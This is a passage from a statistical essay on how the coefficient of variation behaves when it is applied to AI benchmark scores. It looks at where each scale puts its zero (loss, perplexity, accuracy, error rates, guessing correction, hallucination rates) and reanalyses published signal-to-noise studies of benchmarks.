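If the floor is well above zero, the CV of the whole loss becomes less informative as models improve. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, point out that with enough parameters and data, the fitted loss approaches E however the model is trained. Suppose the floor is 1.69 and the three models' excess losses all halve. The CV of the excess losses stays at 24%, but the CV of the whole losses falls from 4.8% to 2.6%. The gaps between the models have halved in nats but are unchanged relative to the models' average distance from the best possible predictor.

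### Perplexity

Researchers often report perplexity, the exponential of the loss:

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The lowest possible value is 1, because the loss cannot be negative. Losses of 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 nats correspond to perplexities of 7.39, 8.17 and 9.03, which have a CV of 10%. Subtracting 1 from each perplexity, so that perfect prediction scores zero, raises the CV to 11%.

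The perplexities' CV of 10% is close to the standard deviation of the losses, 0.1 nats. When losses are close together, the CV of the perplexities is roughly the standard deviation of the losses in nats, whatever their mean. The irreducible loss, E, doesn't affect the CV either. The lowest perplexity any model could achieve is e to the power E, and dividing every perplexity by it leaves the CV at 10%, whatever the value of E.

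Perplexity avoids the uncertain floor, but its CV depends on the unit of text. If a token averages four bytes, the perplexity per byte is the fourth root of the perplexity per token. The three models then have perplexities per byte of 1.65, 1.69 and 1.73, with a CV of 2.5%. Per ten tokens, the CV is 89%. Changing the unit raises perplexity to a power, which is also why the CV of the exponentiated ECI is ambiguous. The loss has a CV of 4.8% per byte, per token and per ten tokens, because changing the unit only multiplies it by a constant.

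The choice between loss and perplexity affects published comparisons too. On a set of Wikipedia articles, Hoffmann and colleagues reported a perplexity of 7.16 for their model Chinchilla and 7.75 for an earlier one, Gopher. Gopher's perplexity is 8% higher, but its loss is only 4% higher.

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, divide by the mean so that they can compare accuracy with perplexity. Their "signal" is the gap between the best and worst models' scores, divided by the average score. For the three models above, it is 9.5% for loss and 20% for perplexity, so dividing by the mean removes the unit, but the result still depends on which measure is used. Their main measure divides the signal by "noise", the relative standard deviation of a model's scores near the end of training, and is less sensitive to this choice. For models this close together, switching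 from loss to perplexity roughly doubles both signal and noise, so their ratio hardly changes.

### Loss and ability

A true zero for prediction error does not make log-loss proportional to ability. Lewis compares log-loss with reaction time, which psychologists have long used alongside intelligence tests. Reaction time is on a ratio scale, so someone who answers the same questions in half the time is twice as fast, but nobody would conclude that they are twice as clever. Likewise, learning 1,000 more words of a language is a bigger improvement for someone who knows 2,000 than for someone who knows 30,000.

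An AI model's speed can be completely unrelated to its ability, since a company can make the model respond faster by running it on more hardware. Lewis thinks prediction error has a similar weakness as a measure of capability. A large advance in capability could show up as a small reduction in error, or the reverse, so halving a model's error need not double what it can do.

Equal reductions in loss require different proportional increases in parameters. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, with unlimited data, lowering the loss from 2.2 to 2.1 multiplies the required parameter count by about 1.9, and lowering it from 2.1 to 2.0 multiplies it by a further 2.3. Parameter count isn't a measure of ability, but it also has a true zero, and the CV of these three models' parameter counts would be very different from the CV of their losses.

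Lewis's objection rules out reading a CV of 4.8% as the spread of the models' abilities, or reading the 24% or 36% obtained by subtracting a floor that way. A better estimate of the floor would not help, because how prediction error relates to ability is unknown. The objection does not affect claims about prediction itself, such as that one model needs 5% fewer bits than another to store the same text, whether or not it answers questions about that text any better.

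## Whether percentage and standardised scores have a usable zero

Accuracy has a natural zero, because a model that solves none of a test's 200 problems scores 0%. A model that solves 40 has solved twice as many as one that solves 20. Stevens's rules therefore allow a CV of accuracies. Lewis, who is sceptical of most ratios of AI capability, agrees that benchmark scores are in themselves a ratio scale, so 20% is double 10%.

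A percentage has several natural zeros. Counting failures instead of successes puts the zero at a perfect score. On a multiple-choice test, counting only the successes beyond what guessing would give puts it at the chance level. People have good reasons for using each of these, and the CV can differ between them by a factor of ten. Standardised scores have no natural zero.

### Successes and failures

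Three models with accuracies of 90%, 92% and 94% have a mean of 92% and a standard deviation of 2 points, so their CV is 2.2%. Their error rates are 10%, 8% and 6%. The standard deviation is still 2 points, but the mean is now 8%, and the CV is 25%. For accuracies with mean m and standard deviation σ, both written as fractions,

$$\mathrm{CV}_{\text{accuracy}} = \frac{\sigma}{m} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{CV}_{\text{error}} = \frac{\sigma}{1-m}$$

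The coefficient of variation for the percentage of problems solved equals the one for the percentage failed only when the mean is 50%. Scale type is no reason to prefer either, because solved problems and failed problems are both counts with a true zero.

Both zeros also depend on which items are in the test. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) argue that a benchmark score at best measures performance on one dataset and task, and that wider conclusions need further assumptions. Lewis makes the related point that a score of zero seldom means complete inability. A model that fails every research problem in physics may still pass an undergraduate physics exam.

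Test-makers can therefore change a CV by changing which problems they include. For its overall index of model ability, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) uses only 40 of the 70 problems in CritPt v2, a test of research-level physics. It dropped the other 30 because seven leading models had solved them in all five attempts. On the remaining 40, GPT-6 Astra scores 72%, GPT-6.1 Sol 69%, Claude Opus 5.5 61% and Kimi K3.1 Pro 45%, which gives a CV of 20%. If these four models also solved all 30 dropped problems, their scores on the full test would be 84%, 82%, 78% and 69%, with a CV of 9%.

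The CV of their error rates would be 32% on either version, because problems that every model solves add no errors and so shrink all the error rates by the same factor. Adding problems that no model solves would instead leave the CV of the accuracies unchanged and lower the CV of the error rates.

### Correction for guessing

On a multiple-choice test, a model that knows nothing still gets some answers right. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share κ of the questions and picks at random among k options on the rest. Its accuracy is then

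$$p = \kappa + \frac{1-\kappa}{k} \qquad\text{so}\qquad \kappa = \frac{p - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

The second formula is the usual correction for guessing. It gives 0 to a model that scores at chance and 1 to a model with a perfect score.

With four options, accuracies of 26%, 28% and 30% become 1.3%, 4.0% and 6.7%. The CV rises from 7% to 67%, because the correction subtracts 25 points from the mean while leaving the gaps in proportion. The same correction barely affects strong models. For accuracies of 90%, 92% and 94%, it raises the CV from 2.2% to 3.0%. It has no effect on the CV of error rates at any level, since

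$$1 - \kappa = \frac{1-p}{1-1/k}$$

and dividing every error rate by the same number changes only the unit.

The corrected score also depends on the number of options. Artificial Analysis runs Global-MMLU-Lite, a multilingual knowledge test with four options per question, and MMMU-Pro, a test with images and ten options. An accuracy of 28% corresponds to a corrected score of 4% on Global-MMLU-Lite and 20% on MMMU-Pro.

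For measuring knowledge, the chance level is a better zero than 0%. But the correction for guessing assumes that each answer is either known or guessed at random from all the options. A model that can always rule out two of four options, and then guesses between the other two, scores 50% on average. Its corrected score is one third, although it can't identify any correct answer without guessing. Some models also score below the chance level, through bad luck or misleading questions, and their corrected scores are negative.

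Some test-makers subtract points for wrong answers even when blind guessing would almost never succeed. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a test of factual questions with open answers. Its index is

$$\mathrm{OI} = 100\cdot\frac{c - i}{c + p + i + a}$$

where c, p and i are the numbers of correct, partially correct and incorrect answers, and a is the number of questions that the model declined to answer. On a true-or-false test, right minus wrong is exactly the correction for guessing. Here the penalty of one point expresses a judgement that a false answer is as bad as a correct one is good, and a different judgement would put the zero elsewhere.

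A model scores zero on this index if it gives as many wrong answers as right ones, or if it declines every question. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that always declined would have come fourth among the 36 they tested, since only three scored above zero. Because scores can be negative, a group's mean can be close to zero, which makes the CV useless. A group with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 20 points would have a CV of 4,000%. If every score fell by half a point, the mean would be zero and the CV would be undefined.

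### Counting harms or counting safe answers

The same test produces a safety measure, the hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as the share of a model's non-correct responses that are wrong, as opposed to partial answers or admissions that it doesn't know:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p + i + a}$$

Artificial Analysis published the rates below in two announcements, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). The last column is the complement, which the firm calls the non-hallucination rate.

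| Model | Reasoning setting | Hallucination rate | Complement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Max | 59% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Max | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% | 89% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% | 96% |
| Mean | | 31% | 69% |
| CV | | 89% | 40% |

The standard deviation is 27.5 points in both columns, so the coefficients of variation, 89% and 40%, differ only because the means differ. Ratios between two models also depend on which column is used. GPT-6.2 Astra's hallucination rate is about 15 times Gemini 4 Argon's, while Argon's complement is only 2.3 times Astra's.

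The comparison is imperfect. The settings have different names, although "high" is the highest that Argon offers, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The rates also have different denominators, because each covers only the questions that the model didn't answer correctly. Carbon answers 58% of the 3,000 questions correctly and Argon 48%, so Carbon's rate covers about 1,260 questions and Argon's about 1,560. Carbon's rate is 2.75 times Argon's, but as a share of all questions, Carbon's wrong answers (4.6%) are only about 2.2 times Argon's (2.1%).

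The choice of what to count is justified when a count of zero also means zero of the quantity somebody cares about. Suppose a publisher asks each model 10,000 questions that the model cannot answer correctly. At the published rates, GPT-6.2 Astra would produce 5,900 false statements and Gemini 4 Argon would produce 400. If an editor takes ten minutes to correct each one, the publisher's bill is proportional to the hallucination rate, and the relative spread of that bill across the four models is 89%. The complement would be the right choice for someone paid a fixed sum for each response without a false answer.

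Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that a model should never make up facts, but that attempts that might fail are useful in coding. A programmer with good tests can easily discard failed attempts, so only the successes matter. Lewis's two examples are more extreme. Counting failures suits an autopilot, because nearly all the value may lie in eliminating the last fraction of a percent of errors. For scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero could be transformative, so it makes more sense to count successes.

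Many uses fall in between. Suppose a user needs one minute to look up an answer when the model gives none or only part of one, and ten minutes to recover from a false answer. The user then spends an average of 1 + 9h minutes per question, where h is the hallucination rate. For the four models, this time ranges from 1.4 to 6.3 minutes, with a CV of 65%. That CV appears in neither column of the table, because a response without a false answer still takes the user a minute.

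An analyst without a purpose like these has no basis for choosing one CV over the other, and the choice can change the direction of a trend. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI changed figures in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra on the day of publication. The revision lowered the hallucination rate, on OpenAI's own measure, from 4.2% to 2% for Astra and from 12.2% to 9.4% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This moved the two models further apart in relative terms as measured by the CV of their hallucination rates, which rose from 69% to 92%. But the CV of the complements (100% minus each rate) fell from 6.2% to 5.5%, as did the gap between the models, from 8.0 to 7.4 percentage points.

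### Why harder tests show larger CVs

Even when everyone agrees to count successes, the size of the CV depends heavily on how hard the test is. One reason is that percentages have an upper limit. For any score x between 0 and 1, x² is no larger than x, so the average of the squared scores cannot exceed the mean m. The variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the mean, which gives

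$$\sigma^2 \le m - m^2 = m(1-m) \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \mathrm{CV} \le \sqrt{\frac{1-m}{m}}$$

A group reaches this ceiling only if every model scores either 0% or 100%. At a mean of 10% the ceiling is 300%, and at a mean of 90% it is 33%. (These figures divide the squared deviations by the number of models, N. Dividing by N − 1, as in the other CVs here, raises the ceiling by a factor of √(N/(N − 1)), or 15% for four models.)

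Chance produces the same pattern. If a model has probability p of solving each of n independent items, the standard deviation of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the sampling noise as a fraction of the score:

$$\text{relative noise} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}$$

Chance alone can make the scores of equally able models vary, and the resulting CV depends on how hard the test is. On a 100-item test, it would be around 30% if each model had a 0.1 probability of answering any item correctly, and around 3.3% if that probability were 0.9.

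| Mean accuracy | Ceiling on the CV of accuracy | Noise in accuracy, 100 items | Noise in error rate, 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 300% | 30% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 90% | 33% | 3.3% | 30% |

The last column shows that for error rates the pattern runs the other way, with more relative noise on easier tests.

Many current tests have fewer than 100 items. Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, has 70. GPT-6 Astra led it in October 2026 with 63%, while most open-weight models scored under 10%. The formula gives a relative noise of 9% at a score of 63% and 36% at a score of 10%. Artificial Analysis runs each task three times, which reduces the noise from individual runs but not the noise from the choice of tasks. If all the noise came from individual runs, the relative noise at a score of 10% would fall from 36% to 21%.

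The formula can overstate how far noise spreads models apart, because all the models take the same test and all benefit if it happens to contain easy items. If equally able models' results on the same item have a correlation of ρ, the expected variance between their scores is 1 − ρ times what the formula implies. With a correlation of 0.5, the 30% becomes 21%. The formula also assumes that the items are independent draws from one population, which is one of Freiesleben and Zezulka's conditions for treating a benchmark score as an estimate of performance on new items. Asking several questions about the same document would break this assumption and usually increase the noise.

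Correcting for guessing lowers the mean, which makes noise larger relative to it. Global-MMLU-Lite has about 400 questions per language, so the score of a model with a true success rate of 28% would have a standard deviation of 2.2 points. That is 8% of its raw score but 75% of the 3 points by which it exceeds chance. The CV of 67% for the three models at 26%, 28% and 30% could therefore come from luck alone.

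Dividing a CV by its ceiling gives the same result whether one counts successes or failures, because the result is proportional to σ/√(m(1 − m)), which stays the same when m is replaced by 1 − m. For four models with the hallucination rates above, the ceiling is 172% for the rate and 77% for the complement, so the CVs of 89% and 40% are both 52% of their ceilings. This ratio still depends on which items are included, because adding easy problems moves every score towards the top of the range.

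### Standardised scores

Within the reference group, standardised scores (z-scores) have a mean of 0, so calculating the CV would require dividing by zero. On the IQ scale, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the group's CV is 15%. On a scale with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, it is 20%. Both percentages follow from the mean and standard deviation the publisher chose for the scale, so anyone can calculate them without testing a model.

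A smaller group within the reference group can have a nonzero mean, so its CV can be defined, but the value depends on the scale. Three models with z-scores of 1, 1.5 and 2 have a CV of 33%. On the scale with a mean of 100 they score 115, 122.5 and 130, with a CV of 6.1%, and on the scale with a mean of 500 their CV is 7.7%. Lewis uses IQ to show how little such ratios mean. Someone with an IQ of 150 is not 50% smarter than average, because psychologists could have set the average at zero, and the same reasoning would then make that person infinitely smarter.

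The intervals can also be set by convention. According to Lewis, classical IQ tests convert people's total scores to ranks and then fit the ranks to a bell curve, so the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 by definition. Researchers who standardise accuracies usually skip the conversion to ranks, so the gaps between models stay in proportion to the gaps in percentage points.

Where the intervals are sound, a standard deviation of z-scores is already a relative spread. The three models' standard deviation of 0.5 means they vary half as much as the reference group, and this holds on every version of the scale. However, it depends on which models are in the reference group. Suppose the group's accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 points. Models at 68%, 70% and 72% then have z-scores with a standard deviation of 0.4. If testers add many old, weak models and the group's standard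 deviation doubles, the figure falls to 0.2, although these models' accuracies haven't changed.

A reader who knows the reference group's mean and standard deviation can also convert the standardised scores back to the original accuracies. Here those are 68%, 70% and 72%, which have a CV of 2.9%. They still have more than one possible zero, like any other percentage.

### Scores relative to a human or random baseline

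Some publishers replace the reference group with two fixed points, such as the score b of a random guesser and the score h of a typical person:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{x - b}{h - b}$$

On a human-normalised scale, a score of 0 means no better than random and 1 means as good as a person. Of the two baselines, only the random one affects the CV, which is σ/(μ − b), where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the raw scores and b is the random baseline. The human baseline only sets the size of the unit, so it cancels when the standard deviation is divided by the mean.

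The human baseline can vary widely even on a single benchmark. For GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 four-option science questions, Artificial Analysis gives an accuracy of 65% for experts with doctorates and 34% for skilled non-experts with web access. Three hypothetical models scoring 40%, 55% and 70% have a CV of 27%. Restating their scores as percentages of a human baseline, as Stanford HAI does with benchmark results, leaves the CV at 27% whether the scores are divided by 65 or by 34. Subtracting the chance level of 25% from each score before dividing raises the CV to 50% with either baseline.

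Describing scores as a percentage above or below the human score moves the zero to the human level. Relative to the experts, the three models are 38% worse, 15% worse and 8% better. These figures have a mean of −15% and a CV of −150%. A group whose average matched the experts exactly would have no CV, because its mean would be zero.

Some percentages count how often a model beats a human baseline. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether models can work out unfamiliar environments, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model beat the company's human baseline for efficient use of actions on 96% of levels. Raising that baseline would lower the percentage by an amount that depends on how narrowly the model had beaten it on each level. One model might no longer beat the baseline on two levels and another on twenty, so the change could raise or lower the CV of several models' percentages.

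Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, a current leaderboard that averages nine tests, normalises one of its components between two points that represent neither people nor guessing. AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, produces Elo ratings on a scale where GPT-5.5 at medium effort has 1,000 points. To combine these with percentages, Artificial Analysis converts each rating to

$$\frac{\text{Elo} - 500}{2000}$$

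and sets any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1. By the ordinary Elo formula, a model with a rating of 500 would still beat GPT-5.5 about 5% of the time, so the zero of the converted score isn't a complete lack of ability. In late October 2026, six leading models had ratings of 1,483, 1,609, 1,638, 1,659 and 1,678, and 1,812. The CV is 6.5% for the ratings and 9.3% for the converted scores.

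The zero of the whole index depends on several such decisions. The non-hallucination rate has a weight of 5%, so a model that declined every factual question would gain 5 points out of 100 without getting one right. Artificial Analysis could instead have subtracted 5% of the hallucination rate. Every model would then score 5 points less, and the gaps between models would stay the same. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, GPT-6 Astra 57, GPT-6.1 Sol 55, Gemini 4 Argon 50 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 46. Their CV is 9.5% on the published index and would be 10.5% with the subtraction. Moving the floor for AA-Briefcase from 500 Elo points to zero, with the same divisor, would add 3.75 points to each published score and lower the CV to 8.9%.

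## Comparing spread across models and across benchmarks

People use the CV to compare the spread of scores both on a single scale and across different scales. If the question is whether this year's models are closer together than last year's on the same scale, the standard deviations are usually enough. Asking whether models differ more in mathematics than in coding involves two scales, so the spreads must first be made comparable, and dividing by the mean is only one way to do that.

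### Two groups on one scale

The ratio of two groups' standard deviations doesn't depend on the scale's zero or unit, because moving the zero changes neither standard deviation and changing the unit multiplies both by the same factor. Two groups of models from Ho and colleagues swapped order by CV when the zero moved. The older group's standard deviation is 0.140 on the original scale and 3.3 on the ECI, and the newer group's is 0.198 and 4.7, about 1.41 times as large on both scales. With three models in each group, this is weak evidence of a real difference. If both groups came from normal distributions with the same standard deviation, one group's standard deviation would be at least 1.41 times the other's about two times in three.

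People divide by the mean anyway because, as Pearson argued, larger things tend to vary more. Biologists have long seen this go wrong. In *On the use of the coefficient of variation*, Pélabon, Hilde and colleagues (2020) found that researchers had calculated CVs of sea temperatures and colour measurements, which are on interval scales. They also warned that, even for traits with a true zero, dividing by the mean removes the effect of size only if the standard deviation grows in proportion to the mean, which many studies never check.

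Their example is the number of eggs that birds lay in one clutch. Across 32 species, the variance grew as the mean to the power 1.31, whereas a constant CV would require a power of 2. The standard deviation grew as the mean to the power 0.655, so doubling the mean clutch size lowers the CV by about 21%. A biologist who saw lower CVs in species with larger clutches might look for an ecological cause, although egg counts would show some such pattern without one. Pélabon and colleagues add that researchers seldom know how the standard deviation would vary with the mean if ecology played no part.

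The same pattern appears in AI research. *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?* (2025) reports the CV of accuracy across open-source models for each language, choosing it over the standard deviation "to account for differences in average accuracy". The CV still has a strong negative correlation with average accuracy. It averages 95.6% for Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, which have relatively little training text, and 70.6% for the other languages. The paper interprets this as greater relative instability where accuracy is low.

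The figures don't show that models differ more in Swahili than in the other languages. If the standard deviation were 20 points in every language, mean accuracies of 21% and 28% would give nearly the same two CVs, 95% and 71%. The languages share a percentage scale, so their standard deviations can be compared directly, although scores near 0% have little room to differ.

*Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (2026) calculates each system's CV across languages and treats a higher value as a sign of weaker generalisation. Suppose one system scores 50, 60 and 70 in three languages and another scores 70, 80 and 90. The gaps between languages are identical, but the CV is 16.7% for the first system and 12.5% for the second. The second system's CV is lower only because it scores higher in every language, which the means already show.

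### What dividing by the mean leaves in

Dividing the standard deviation by the mean removes the units, but it doesn't guarantee a fair comparison between two scales. For objects of constant shape, the CV of volume is about three times the CV of length, because volume is proportional to length cubed. In a collection of published trait measurements, Pélabon and colleagues found that the average CV was nearly 20 times as large for mass as for length, so other factors must have contributed too.

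Their table of scale types still allows a CV on log-interval scales, such as the scale of strengths derived from the ECI. This is fine for describing one chosen version of the scale, but not for comparing the sizes of CVs across versions.

CVs are also hard to compare when the variation has different causes. Pélabon and colleagues imagine growing the same plants at several temperatures, and then at several levels of soil moisture. The CV of plant height has no units in either experiment, but it depends on how wide a range of temperatures or moisture levels the experimenter chose. Temperature and moisture have no common scale, so the two CVs can't show which the plants respond to more.

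The spread of scores on a benchmark also depends on which models were tested. If one leaderboard includes models from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters and another includes only those from 50 billion to 100 billion, the first will probably show more spread even if both tests are equally sensitive. A fair comparison requires testing the same models on both benchmarks.

A quantity and its inverse can also have different CVs. Three models that produce 50, 100 and 400 tokens per second have a CV of 103%, but the same speeds in seconds per token have a CV of 81%. Botta-Dukát (2023), in *Quartile coefficient of variation is more robust than CV*, ranked 79 plant species by the CV of leaf area per gram and by the CV of its inverse, grams per unit of leaf area. Only four species had the same rank under both measures, and one moved 21 places.

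He preferred the quartile coefficient,

$$\frac{Q_3 - Q_1}{Q_3 + Q_1}$$

where Q₁ and Q₃ are the values that a quarter and three quarters of the data fall below. It is essentially the same for a quantity and its inverse, and outliers hardly affect it. But its denominator still depends on the zero, and it still differs between a proportion and its complement, such as accuracy and error rate.

*Benchmark Health Index* (2026) defines a "Robust Coefficient of Variation" as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles of models' scores divided by 100, the full length of a percentage scale. The formula doesn't use the mean, and counting failures instead of successes leaves the result unchanged. Despite its name, the measure is a range in percentage points, so it needs scores with fixed upper and lower limits, and adding items that every model solves makes it smaller.

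### Spread compared with noise

Heineman and colleagues studied whether the spread of scores on a benchmark helps AI developers make decisions. Developers choosing between two collections of training text can rarely afford to train a large model on each, so they usually train small models, see which scores higher, and hope that large models would rank the same way. The team tested this shortcut on 30 benchmarks, using models trained on 25 different collections of text. They measured "decision accuracy", the share of pairs of collections that rank in the same order with small models as with 1-billion-parameter models. Guessing would give 50%.

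In symbols, their signal (the relative spread between models) and noise (the relative variation within one training run) are

$$\text{signal} = \frac{\max_{j,k}|m_j - m_k|}{\bar m} \qquad\qquad \text{noise} = \frac{s}{\bar m_{\text{run}}}$$

Here the m's are different models' final scores, and m̄ is their mean. The standard deviation s and mean m̄_run are calculated from the scores of the last few checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during a training run. The noise is therefore a CV, and the signal is a relative range.

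Measuring checkpoint noise requires only one training run. To see whether it can substitute for measuring other kinds of noise, Heineman and colleagues trained ten models that differed only in their random starting values and ten that differed only in the order of the training data. Across benchmarks, the variation between these models tracked checkpoint noise closely, with R² values of 0.82 and 0.86.

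The ratio of signal to noise correlated with decision accuracy, with an R² of 0.626, while neither signal nor noise alone correlated much with it. For example, MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and CommonsenseQA had almost the same signal in one comparison, 0.054 and 0.056, but MMLU had less than half the noise. Scores from models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted the order of 89% of pairs on MMLU and 69% on CommonsenseQA.

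A relative measure of spread can therefore be a poor guide to whether a test separates models. Among models trained with about as much computing power as the smallest OLMo 2, an open-weight model, the relative range was 81% on GSM Symbolic P2, a hard variant of a school mathematics test, and 18% on HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely ending to a passage. But the relative noise was 22% on the mathematics test and about 0.5% on HellaSwag. The ratio of range to noise was about eleven times as high on HellaSwag, so it separated the models better.

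### Why the zero hardly matters in the ratio

Writing R for the range of the models' scores, the signal-to-noise ratio is

$$\frac{R/\bar m}{s/\bar m_{\text{run}}} = \frac{R}{s}\cdot\frac{\bar m_{\text{run}}}{\bar m}$$

Neither R nor s depends on the zero. Adding a constant c to every score changes only the last factor, which becomes

$$\frac{\bar m_{\text{run}} + c}{\bar m + c}$$

If the two means are equal, this factor is 1 for every c, so the means cancel. In the study of small models, Heineman and colleagues averaged the noise over the same 25 models they used to compute the signal, so the means nearly cancel unless the models' scores differ greatly in relative terms.

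Suppose five models have accuracies of 40%, 42%, 44%, 46% and 48% on a four-option test, each with checkpoint noise of half a percentage point. The range is 8 points, which is 16 times the noise.

| What the scores count | Signal | Average noise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 18.2% | 1.14% | 15.9 |
| Correct answers above the 25% expected from guessing | 42.1% | 2.69% | 15.6 |
| Wrong answers | 14.3% | 0.90% | 16.0 |

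The signal nearly triples between the last row and the second, while the ratio changes by about 2%. Subtracting noise in points from the comparison would be unnecessary here, because R/s gives nearly the same answer without using any means.

The cancellation can fail if the noise comes from one model and the signal from others. In their analysis of larger models, Heineman's team took the noise from OLMo 2 and the signal from at least eight other open-weight models trained with similar computing power. If OLMo 2 averaged 10% on a test and the others averaged 20%, dividing the noise and the signal by their respective means would halve the signal-to-noise ratio. If the test counted wrong answers, the means would be 90% and 80%, and the same division would raise the ratio by an eighth.

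An appendix compares about 20 ways to measure the spread between models. With the relative range as the signal, the R² between the signal-to-noise ratio and decision accuracy was 0.569 in this comparison. The CV did almost as well, at 0.566, whereas the plain range managed only 0.457. This looks like evidence for dividing by the mean, but Heineman and colleagues seem to have kept the noise relative throughout. If so, their ratio for the plain range was

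$$\frac{R}{s/\bar m_{\text{run}}} = \frac{R}{s}\,\bar m_{\text{run}}$$

which favours benchmarks with high average scores for no good reason. The fair rival to the relative ratio is R/s, with neither half divided by a mean, and the algebra predicts that it would do about equally well.

Small differences in the appendix also deserve little weight. The Gini coefficient is by definition half the relative mean distance between pairs of models, so both must have the same R² with any other variable. But the appendix lists R² values of 0.09 for the Gini coefficient and 0.55 for the relative mean distance, so the calculations must have differed by more than the factor of two.

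### Relative noise and relative error

Heineman and colleagues also tried to predict a 13-billion-parameter model's scores from those of smaller models. Benchmarks with more relative noise in the large model's last checkpoints tended to have larger relative prediction errors, with an R² of 0.426. Some link is to be expected, because when a model's score fluctuates at the end of training, no method can reliably predict its final value.

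But both quantities are fractions of nearly the same number, the large model's score:

$$\text{relative noise} = \frac{s}{\bar m_{\text{run}}} \qquad\qquad \text{relative error} = \frac{|\hat m - m|}{m}$$

where m̂ is the predicted score and m the actual one. A low score makes both fractions large. Pearson described this effect in 1897, the year after he introduced the CV. If three quantities vary independently and have small, equal CVs, dividing the first two by the third gives them a correlation of about 0.5.

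The effect on individual benchmarks can be large. The prediction for Minerva MATH was off by 1.08 percentage points and the one for MMLU by 1.68. The model scored about 7% on Minerva MATH and 51% on MMLU, so the errors were 15.3% and 3.3% of the actual scores.

The published tables allow a rough check of how much the shared denominator matters. For 29 benchmarks, they list relative noise, relative error and error in points. Dividing the error in points by the relative error gives the model's score, and multiplying that score by the relative noise gives the noise in points. R² between the logarithms of noise and error is about 0.58 when both are relative and about 0.23 when both are in points. These values are imprecise because the published noise figures are heavily rounded, but much of the link seems to come from the shared denominator. The rest is consistent with noise limiting how well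 anyone can predict a score.

### What changes with bits per byte

A benchmark can also be scored by log-loss, measured as the bits per byte a model needs to encode the correct answers. Heineman and colleagues found that this greatly improved the signal-to-noise ratio of most benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Ratio with the usual score | Ratio with bits per byte | Decision accuracy with the usual score | Decision accuracy with bits per byte |
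|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| Minerva MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | 5.5 | 41.9 | 68.7% | 65.7% |
| WinoGrande | 4.6 | 3.6 | 49.7% | 75.0% |

Small models solve almost none of the programming and mathematics problems, so their accuracies are of little use for telling which model is better. Bits per byte can still show that one model assigns the correct solution a higher probability than another does. The gain from switching to bits per byte probably doesn't come from the change of zero, since the means nearly cancel in each ratio. The ratio is also an imperfect guide to decision accuracy, because the two moved in opposite directions on CommonsenseQA and WinoGrande.

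Decision accuracy improved on 90% of the benchmarks, but by definition it compares small and large models on the same measure. The 95.3% figure for MBPP therefore measures how well small models predict which large model will have fewer bits per byte, not which will write more working programs.

Switching to bits per byte also reduced the relative prediction error on 73% of the benchmarks. This result depends more on where zero is set. On Minerva MATH 500, the prediction missed the large model's accuracy by 17 percentage points. Because the model scored only about 6%, the relative error was 306%. Relative to the error rate of about 94%, the same miss would be 18%. With bits per byte, the relative error was 0.7%, which is lower than either figure, but the size of the improvement depends on whether one counts successes or failures.

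### A signal-to-noise ratio that is an inverted CV

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their random starting values. For each benchmark, they treated the mean of the ten final scores as the signal and divided it by the scores' standard deviation. This ratio is 1 divided by the CV, so it depends just as much on where the scale's zero is set.

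Subtracting the score expected from guessing shows how much that score affects the coefficient of variation. The last column of the next table gives the paper's measure of how steadily scores rose during training, averaged over the runs. This measure depends only on the order of the scores, and a value of 1 means they never fell.

| Benchmark | Mean score | Chance | Mean divided by standard deviation | The same after subtracting chance | Steadiness of improvement |
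|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25.9% | 25% | 52 | 1.7 | 0.09 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 11.9% | 0% | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.79 |
| GSM8K | 4.1% | 0% | 7.9 | 7.9 | 0.74 |
| ARC Challenge (science) | 39.7% | 25% | 46 | 17 | 0.88 |
| HellaSwag | 70.1% | 25% | 608 | 391 | 0.99 |

Most of MMLU's "signal" is the 25% that guessing would give, because the models had learned almost nothing that MMLU could detect. This makes MMLU look nearly eight times as informative as HumanEval on the published figures. Subtracting the chance score puts MMLU last, which agrees with its very low steadiness.

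Madaan and colleagues also compared accuracy with a continuous measure, the probability that a model assigns to an answer. The mean divided by the standard deviation was higher for the continuous measure on every benchmark they compared. On HellaSwag, this ratio was 1,921 for the continuous measure and 608 for accuracy. But the mean of the continuous measure on HellaSwag was only 0.283, and a model with no preference among four options would give each a probability of 0.25. After subtracting 0.25 from both means, the ratio is about 226 for the continuous measure, lower than the 391 for accuracy.

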